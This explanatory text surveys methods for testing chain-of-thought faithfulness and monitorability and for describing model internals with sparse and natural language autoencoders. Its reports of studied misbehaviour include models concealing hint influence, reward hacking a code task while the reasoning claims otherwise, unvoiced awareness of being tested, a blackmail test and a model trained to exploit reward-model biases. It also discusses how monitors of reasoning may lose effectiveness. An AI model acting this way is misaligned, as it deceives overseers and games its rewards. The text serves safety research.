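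Neither a model's size nor its accuracy reliably predicted its faithfulness. Faithfulness rose from 42% to 73% between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but fell from 32% to 28% between the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss. After Han and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

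Tests that alter or remove steps have several limitations. Deleting a step shows whether the model can answer without it, but not always whether the model normally uses it. If a tester deletes "18 − 19" and the model still answers 96, the model may have ignored the step all along, or it may normally use the step and have redone the multiplication when it was missing. Altered text can also be so odd that the model reacts to the oddness. Rewording a step without changing its meaning is a useful control, since a model that depends on the content should give the same answer. These tests also require editing the model's reasoning, which many commercial services prevent. When Han and colleagues tried to get around this by supplying the flawed reasoning in conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

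### When a step controls the answer but gives a false reason

Suppose a model that screens job applications is biased against an applicant because of their name. The bias leads it to write "this candidate lacks experience", and it then recommends rejection based on that sentence. If a tester changes the sentence to "this candidate has ample experience", the recommendation changes too. The written step passes every test above, but it is still a false account of the decision because it omits the influence of the name.

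Altering a step tests the link from that step to the answer. To test the link from the question to the step, researchers change something in the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The reasons they wrote for choosing (A) almost never mentioned the pattern.

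Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and kept the cases where the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

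The comparison without the hint is essential because, if the model would have chosen the same option anyway, its explanation can omit the hint and still be faithful. Some answers still switch by chance, and Chen and colleagues had to correct for that. Researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging the hint. A model that writes "the professor suggests B" and then works the problem independently has mentioned the hint without saying that it affected the answer.

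The larger limitation of a hint test is that it checks only whether the model discloses the influence the tester planted. A model might disclose that a professor's note affected its answer but not that an applicant's name did, so the tester should plant the influences that would matter in the model's actual job.

### Measuring how far the answer's probability moves

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured confidence. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Ye and colleagues took the logit of the correct answer, subtracted the highest logit among the wrong ones, and divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. Call this margin LD. They corrupted one step, deleted everything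 after it, measured the margin again and computed:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near zero means the corruption made little difference, and a negative score means it made the model more confident in the correct answer.

Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Coder both scored above 96 on grade-school maths problems. On logic puzzles, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek 20.6. Gemma 2 got 99% of the same puzzles right but scored −52.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning was a rationalisation of an answer it had already reached. This slightly overstates the result, because steps with no influence would score near zero, whereas Gemma's written steps lowered its confidence.

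Ye and colleagues also found that the effect of corrupting a step peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and fell sharply after that. In a six-step maths solution, the peak came at step five. They call this point the reasoning horizon and suggest that later steps are mostly formatting. However, the curve is hard to interpret because of the study's design. Corrupting step two also deletes steps three to six, so a drop in confidence could come from the error or from the missing steps. A cleaner comparison would delete the same steps without introducing the error.

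Each of these tests needs its own corruption or hint. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted measures that would work on any task. With P for the question (the prompt), C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they ask for three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who reads only the reasoning has little doubt about the answer.
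- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that once the reasoning is known, the question adds nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The job-screening model meets the first and third criteria, and it can also meet the second, since "lacks experience" may fully determine the recommendation. All three concern whether the model reaches its answer through the text, and none requires the text to be true. Completeness can also penalise an explanation that is honest but brief. A model that writes only "2 × 9 = 18" has to get the 19 from the question, which the measure counts as bypassing the text.

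Jia and colleagues measured necessity by comparing the model's answer probabilities with the reasoning visible and hidden. They also calculated how sensitive the answer was to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of each word, and how that sensitivity was divided between the reasoning and the question. They then tested the measures on two models, using cases where the answer had changed after a hint. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B had admitted the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the measure based on hiding the reasoning wrongly ranked the DeepSeek model higher.

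Jia and colleagues treat that reversal as a bias in the measure, but it may have a simpler cause. The hint stays in the question when the reasoning is hidden, so a model that openly follows hints can still follow this one and appear not to have needed its reasoning. A model can admit an influence without depending on the written text, or the reverse. The validation is weak in any case, because it ranks only two models and a random ranking would be right half the time.

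### Training a model to use its steps

Developers usually train reasoning models first to imitate worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model after each stage. MiMo-7B passed their test 60% of the time after imitation and 46% after reinforcement learning was added, while Olmo-3-7B fell from 61% to 51%. This is likely because imitation rewards the whole text, including the connection between reasoning and answer, while the usual reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and the format. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage left MiMo at 59%, about where it started, so the drop may come from combining the two.

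Jia and colleagues kept the rewards as they were and changed how the model learns from them. They tried four methods:

- While calculating an update, hide the question from the tokens of the answer, so that only the reasoning can help predict them.
- Leave that calculation alone, but stop the update from strengthening direct connections between question and answer.
- Let only the tokens of the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the network's weights.
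- Disturb the model's internal representation of the question during the update, so that relying on it directly becomes less rewarding.

In one of Jia and colleagues' training tasks, the model had to repair faulty code. It could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, which passed the visible tests, while its reasoning described a search for the bug. In another task, it solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers report that their methods made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning and improved results on their general measures, and that in some settings the models also became less likely to follow a wrong hint.

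Even when the question is hidden while the model writes its answer, the answer can still depend on information about the question that isn't in the written reasoning. The model had access to the question while it wrote that reasoning, so its activations at those positions can contain the extra information.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes a different approach, training the model so that its chain of thought retains as much information as possible about its output. The training uses no feedback from a monitor, the program or person who reads the reasoning to catch bad behaviour, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one. The method largely restored the usefulness of the reasoning in models that earlier training had degraded, and it helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. This is a gain in what Jia and colleagues call sufficiency.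 Text that lets a monitor reliably predict what the model will do is useful even if the model did not work out its answer from that text.

Sun found that training on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve the others, and this applies to all of these methods. A developer who trains on one test should therefore report results on another.

### Designs that force the answer through the steps

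A designer can also control what each part of the system reads. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. In their strictest version, called factored decomposition, a model splits a question into sub-questions, and a copy of the model answers each one in a separate context. Each copy sees only its own sub-question, which may include answers to earlier ones. The model then receives the sub-questions with their answers and produces a final answer.

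For the earlier claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States, one copy answers where the riots happened and another answers which county has the most people. Nothing in the second copy's context indicates that Los Angeles County is the wanted answer, so it can't adjust its answer to match. Only text passes between the contexts, so activations can't carry information between them, as they can in Jia and colleagues' method. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues truncated the reasoning or put mistakes in it, final answers changed more often under factored decomposition than with an ordinary chain of thought. Factored decomposition was somewhat less accurate.

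Radhakrishnan's design leaves the first and last steps unchecked. The model that writes the sub-questions sees the whole question and can phrase them to suggest an answer. For example, it can ask "Is Los Angeles County the most populous?" instead of the more neutral "Which county is the most populous?" The model that writes the final answer also sees the original question and can ignore the sub-answers. A tester can check this last step by changing one sub-answer, such as the location of the riots to Chicago, and seeing whether the final answer changes to match. The design resembles a team of agents, where a tester can change a single message and replay the run.

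In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) removed the language model from the last stage. The model translates the question into a program, with comments in ordinary language, and conventional software runs the program to get the answer. For the candle, the program might set hours to 5 − 1 and the answer to 2 × hours. The software doesn't receive the question, so skip-step reasoning is impossible at that stage, and changing the 5 to a 6 always changes the answer to 10. The method was also more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of the ten datasets they tried.

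Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that this guarantee covers only the path from program to answer, not the translation of the question into a program. The model could work out 8 without writing anything down and then write a program that computes 8 or simply states it. A comment such as "hours the candle burned" has no effect on the program's output, because the software skips comments when it runs the program. A tester can compare each line with the question, as with the gold outputs of a designed module, and can change a number in the question to see whether the right line changes with it. Many questions, such as whether a contract clause is fair, have no natural translation into a program.

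### Answers that need no written steps

The simplest test is to ask the model for the answer without any written steps. If it nearly always fails, the steps must help produce the answer when it succeeds with them, though they may still misdescribe how they help. If it succeeds without them, it could have skipped the steps, and the tester needs the other checks to find out whether it did.

Models are getting better at reasoning without writing their steps down. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described monitoring a model's written reasoning as much better for detecting misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage might not survive changes in training and scale. In November 2026, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined two warning signs in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model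 lifecycle?*: how well a model reasons without writing anything, and how far it can control what its written reasoning shows. Unwritten reasoning improved as base models (models before their later training) got better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity. Some changes in architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

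Pachocki and colleagues call both signs imperfect proxies, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with perplexity and asked every leading developer to publish the two measurements side by side. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, judging by its pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

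A faithfulness result therefore applies only to the model and tasks tested, and it may not hold for the model's next version. If one version needs five written steps to solve a problem, the next may need none but still write all five. Testers should rerun the no-reasoning test on each new version, using problems hard enough that the model still fails without its steps.

Some newer models carry their intermediate steps forward as lists of numbers instead of writing them as text, which saves time and is called latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) adapts the hint test to such models. It compares each answer with the one the model gives without the hint to see whether the hint mattered, then measures how well different monitors can detect that. Because the steps are not text, someone has to work out what the numbers represent before a tester can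 read or edit the steps.

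## Writing descriptions of components that training produced

The parts of a trained network don't come with names, so anyone who wants to explain the network has to choose which parts to treat as components and then describe each one, based on either what activates it or how it affects the output.

### Choosing the unit

The simplest component is a neuron, which produces one number on each input. Language models also have attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers describe a head by the tokens it draws on and the information it copies. Neurons and heads are easy to locate because engineers built them into the design, but training does not give each one a single function, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

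Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, summarise the superposition hypothesis, the usual account of why a neuron can lack a simple description. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron helps represent many of them. For example, a layer with two neurons could use the direction (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for Tuesdays and (0.71, 0.71) for French text. The first neuron then responds to both dogs and French text, so it has no simple description, although each of the three directions does. This works as long as the three seldom occur together.

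A researcher can also divide up the weights, which, unlike activations, stay the same from one input to the next. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original. Each piece must be simple, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. A piece is part of the mechanism itself and can span several layers. The method's first tests used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Most work on describing components still uses features, usually from a sparse autoencoder.

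### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths fᵢ, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those proportions to give a reconstruction x̂. The list is longer than x, but most of its entries should be zero. The standard training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ, where x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ and every fᵢ ≥ 0

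The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions instead fix how many features can be active at once.

In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder can rebuild the activation (0.71, 0.71) exactly as French at strength 1, or as dogs and Tuesdays at strength 0.71 each. The penalty is λ for French and 1.42λ for the pair, so training favours French. That is usually the right choice, but it is wrong for a text about a dog on a Tuesday. The features therefore depend on both the network and the assumption that few things are present at once.

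Šekrst and Geld point out that no term in the loss rewards readable features. A dictionary of unreadable directions with the same error and sparsity would have the same loss.

The sparsity penalty also guarantees some error. If a feature has strength a and overlaps with no other, and the autoencoder gives it activation f, its share of the loss is (a − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero when a is below λ/2, so the autoencoder understates strong features and drops faint ones. It may also have no feature for something that was rare in its training data.

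The error, x − x̂, has no description, but the network still uses it. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024), OpenAI reported that passing GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features made the model perform like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. Correct labels for all 16 million features would not have explained the lost performance. Anyone who publishes labelled features should report the size of the error and how much the model's output changes when x̂ replaces x.

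### Labelling a component from the inputs that activate it

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated labelling in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Other researchers later applied the procedure to features:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the component's activation at each token.
2. Show a language model some excerpts that activate the component strongly, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description.
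3. Look for near misses, which are inputs that fit the description but do not activate the component, or that activate it without fitting.
4. Revise the description to account for them, and test it on new text.

Bills and colleagues did the third step by asking GPT-4 to invent possible counterexamples and checking how the neuron responded.

A component's description depends on which excerpts the labeller sees. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which presents an alternative to sparse autoencoders, gives sample excerpts for one component of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The three excerpts tied for the highest activation, 4.331, are all questions that begin "How to", about a software error, a trigonometric identity and web programming. A labeller who saw only these might write "technical how-to questions". But "How do we promote your campaign?", from a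 text about charity fundraising, has an activation of 3.211, which supports the simpler description "the word 'How'". Useful near misses would be a technical question that begins with "What" and a sentence with "how" in the middle.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built an open pipeline for this work and described it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The pipeline includes guidelines for writing descriptions that hold across a wider range of activating texts, and several scoring methods that take less compute. Using it, the researchers found features much easier to interpret than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons.

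Some more recent methods give the labelling to an agent that designs its own test inputs, runs them and revises its description. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their own features and found that a model explained its own computations better than a different model explained them.

All these methods share a weakness that Bills and colleagues acknowledged. A label can predict a component's activity well only because it names something that usually accompanies the real cause. If every French text in the sample were a recipe and every recipe were in French, "recipes" and "French" would predict equally well until someone tested the component on an English recipe.

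### Describing what a component promotes

A description of what activates a component leaves out what the component does next. A component that responds to "How" might raise the probability of "to", "do" or "many" as the next word, or it might mark the sentence as a question for later layers, and the same inputs would activate it in either case.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) presents two ways to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and lists the highest-scoring words. The second sets the feature to a high value and lists the words that become more probable. In both methods, a language model then turns the list into a description. These descriptions captured a feature's effect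 on the output better than descriptions based on the inputs that activate it. Combining the two kinds of description worked best on tests of both a feature's inputs and its effect on the output. The output-based descriptions also helped the researchers find inputs that activate features that had seemed never to activate.

A labeller should write separate descriptions of what a component responds to and what it promotes, because either could be true without the other. For example, a component could respond to "How" without promoting "to".

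### Asking questions about an internal state

Even with labels for millions of features, someone still has to combine the labels to describe what the model represents at a given moment. Another approach is to train a language model to read a whole activation and answer in ordinary sentences.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer open questions about activations, a task they named LatentQA. The training data come from prompts with known contents. For example, researchers instruct a model to talk like a pirate and record its activations during a conversation. Another language model writes questions and answers about the instruction, and the decoder learns to answer the questions from the activations alone. The decoder did better than competing methods at uncovering hidden instructions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation beyond such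 training data as one of the method's open problems.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained "oracles" on a more varied set of about a million examples, adding yes-or-no questions and a task of predicting the text before or after a passage. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles often guessed wrongly, and they answered even when their confidence was low.

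In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), better training data made the answers less vague and reduced invented details, though these remained common. Repeated sampling can help identify some wrong answers. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) also found that agreement between samples gave the best measure of confidence for free-text answers. Agreement filters out random guesses, but not mistakes that an oracle makes consistently.

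A decoder may also answer correctly without using anything in the activation beyond the input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) took a test that LatentQA's developers had used, with questions such as which currency the United States uses, and gave it to an ordinary model that saw only the input text. This model matched the LatentQA decoder's average accuracy of 64% on Llama and beat it on Ministral, 68% to 61%. The decoder could have recovered "United States" from the activation and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. When the decoder knew facts that the target model did not, it often reported them as if the target knew them. A tester should therefore run the text-only comparison and include questions on which the decoder's knowledge differs from the target's.

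### How a natural language autoencoder works

LatentQA decoders and activation oracles learn mostly from cases where researchers already know the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA works like a sparse autoencoder but uses English text in place of the list of feature strengths.

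1. The target model reads a text, and the researcher records its activation h at one token in one layer.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of a few short passages.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the explanation without seeing h and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖².

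The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many inputs. A reconstructor that always returns h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

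Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both copies on these descriptions gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbaliser's style close to its starting point. The preparation and the penalty make the English readable, because the reconstruction objective alone would reward any text that the reconstructor could decode.

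On five evaluations, the explanations became more informative over training, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying the original text from the explanation rose from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would do well on all five, so these evaluations track progress in training and don't show that NLAs reveal anything unavailable elsewhere. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE, which is evidence against codes hidden in the wording.

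NLAs take a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to apply an NLA to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An NLA also describes an activation as a whole, and nobody can trace a given sentence of the description back to a particular part of the activation.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

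Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had classified the user as a native speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

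In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features contribute to an output, also showed that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result.

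The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any explanation described the situation as an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, in which the model never voiced suspicion, and 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

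These percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens and do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own text did, apparently because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

### The auditing benchmark

Anthropic ran a test with a known answer on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. The biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, came from a made-up academic paper. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

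Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even those with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. They raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data, but did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the invented paper was easy to find.

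The researchers built the NLA from the altered model, so the NLA's weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper. Some of what the verbaliser wrote may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation, which is the problem Li and colleagues found. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters more to someone claiming that the model represented the idea at a particular token.

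An auditor may have to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model without a new NLA for it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between the activations of an original model and those of a copy trained to hide a word, and recovered the word for most copies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that unmodified NLAs named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of token positions, so an auditor would need to read their output at many positions.

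### Why good reconstruction does not make every sentence true

NLA explanations contain many false statements. When Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the text did not mention. According to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were right about a text's theme 64% of the time, about named entities 28% of the time and about details 24% of the time.

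Šekrst and Geld explain why training permits this. The reconstructor needs text that identifies the activation, and text can do that without describing it correctly. They imagine an explanation whose first half lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second half describes the state's purpose as softening bad news. If the first half is enough to locate the activation, training does not penalise a false second half. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, training rewards the verbaliser for moving the estimate closer to h, whether or not the words are true.

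The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* support this. The paper prepared one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B normally and another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Preparation | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may supply much of the information needed for reconstruction. In a related test, every training description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 steps. Training therefore discards words that do not help reconstruction, but it can keep false claims if they are useful for it.

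In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in a released NLA's explanations with false ones. Only about 2% of the specific claims noticeably affected reconstruction. That figure is a lower limit, because the test often missed information known to be present. In a small artificial setting, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false words that the verbaliser and reconstructor had learned to use as signals. Most of the dependence on those words disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor read the same text. The paraphrasing test might miss such a code, because a good paraphrase preserves the false claim.

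The loss can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that when h and ĥ both have length 1, the lowest possible expected error for an explanation is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that the explanation could describe. Suppose h is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is then zero, so the lowest expected error is 2. An explanation that correctly narrows the options to left and right still leaves an average of zero, so it earns no extra reward.

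Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. A separate model could still classify the original text from those explanations with 79% to 86% accuracy. An explanation can therefore be useful for identifying a text's subject even when the text doesn't support most of its claims.

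Lek and colleagues propose giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and training it to remove the noise. In the example, the noisy copy might leave "up" and "right" as likely options, and the explanation would then rule out "up". This method kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but the reward still does not require claims to be true.

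### Corroborating an explanation by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for recurring themes, give more weight to claims that appear at several nearby tokens, and use NLAs to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. They do not treat reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

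The language-switching case is the strongest example of this approach, because the faulty training data existed whether or not the NLA was right. The researchers also edited explanations and fed the resulting change back into the model. In one experiment, they changed the planned rhyme in an explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the model's rhyme changed to match about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the claims easiest to corroborate are those that least need it. An auditor can check a claim about the input against the text, but has no record of a production model's hidden goals or beliefs. To check the NLA's measurements of test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test", and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The measurements moved in the expected direction each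 time, though some of the differences for rewritten prompts were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it could represent artificial wording or benchmark formatting, and that none of the three comparisons shows it is a belief about being tested.

A further experiment could distinguish between these readings by pairing artificial wording with convincing evidence of real use, and natural wording with evidence of a test. Until someone runs it, "this state is more common on test-like inputs" is better supported than "the model believes it is being tested".

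## Scoring a description against the component's activity

A label such as "the word 'How'" predicts when a component will be active. A tester can check the prediction by gathering new inputs, deciding which fit the label, and comparing those with the inputs that activate the component. Researchers score this comparison in many ways, but several popular scores hardly change when a label is far too broad or far too narrow.

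### Two lists and a score

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brought the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each method compares two lists with one entry per input. The activation vector a holds the component's activations, and the concept vector c holds the probability that the label fits each input, such as the share of human raters who said it did.

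Some scores use these numbers directly. Others first turn them into ones and zeros, for instance by giving a 1 to the top 5% of activations and to every concept value of at least 0.5. Call the resulting lists A and C, write |A| for the number of ones in A, and write A·C for the number of inputs that have a 1 in both. The main scores are:

- Recall = A·C / |A|, the share of activating inputs that fit the label.
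- Precision = A·C / |C|, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the component.
- F1 = 2A·C / (|A| + |C|), again the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = A·C / (|A| + |C| − A·C), the number of inputs with a 1 in both lists divided by the number with a 1 in either.
- Correlation = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐσ꜀), where n is the number of inputs, ā and c̄ are averages, and σₐ and σ꜀ are standard deviations. It uses the original numbers and reaches 1 when the two lists rise and fall exactly together.

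In these formulas, the label is the prediction and the component's activity is the fact. Precision and recall were the other way around for the designed picture modules, where the module's output was the prediction and a person's answer was the fact. Papers on neurons use both conventions, so it helps to check which one a paper follows.

An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how the scores differ. A neuron is active only on pets, and the test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A is therefore (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). C is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the label "dog" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal".

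| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal" because both labels fit every picture that activates the neuron. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet" because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU, F1 or correlation. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because that label fits all six pictures, so the test set needs some pictures without animals. IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so only one needs to be reported.

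### Which scores notice a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues used the two kinds of error to test the scores. In the missing-labels test, they took a label that suited a neuron and changed a random half of its ones to zeros, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they changed random zeros to ones until the number of ones had doubled, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The tests covered real neurons from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a label perfectly.

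Of 18 scores, five passed, eleven failed and two gave inconclusive results. The table gives the average share of real neurons whose score fell.

| Score | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
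| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | fail |

Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over every cut-off for counting the label as present. AUC is the chance that a random activating input has a higher concept value than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on those that don't.

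The flaw in recall as a score matters most in practice because many studies measure only recall. They show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. For a neuron that responds to pets, the overly broad label "animal" would score as well as "pet". Top-and-random sampling, which takes half the inputs from the highest activations and half at random, has nearly the same fault.

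Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a component is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label fits those 10 and 10 others. The label is wrong on half the inputs it fits, so its precision is 0.5. But its accuracy, the share of all inputs on which label and component agree, is 99.9%, and its AUC is 0.9995. Both scores are high because the 9,980 inputs where the component is inactive and the label doesn't fit far outnumber the ten errors. Features in a sparse autoencoder are designed to activate rarely, so this is the usual case for them.

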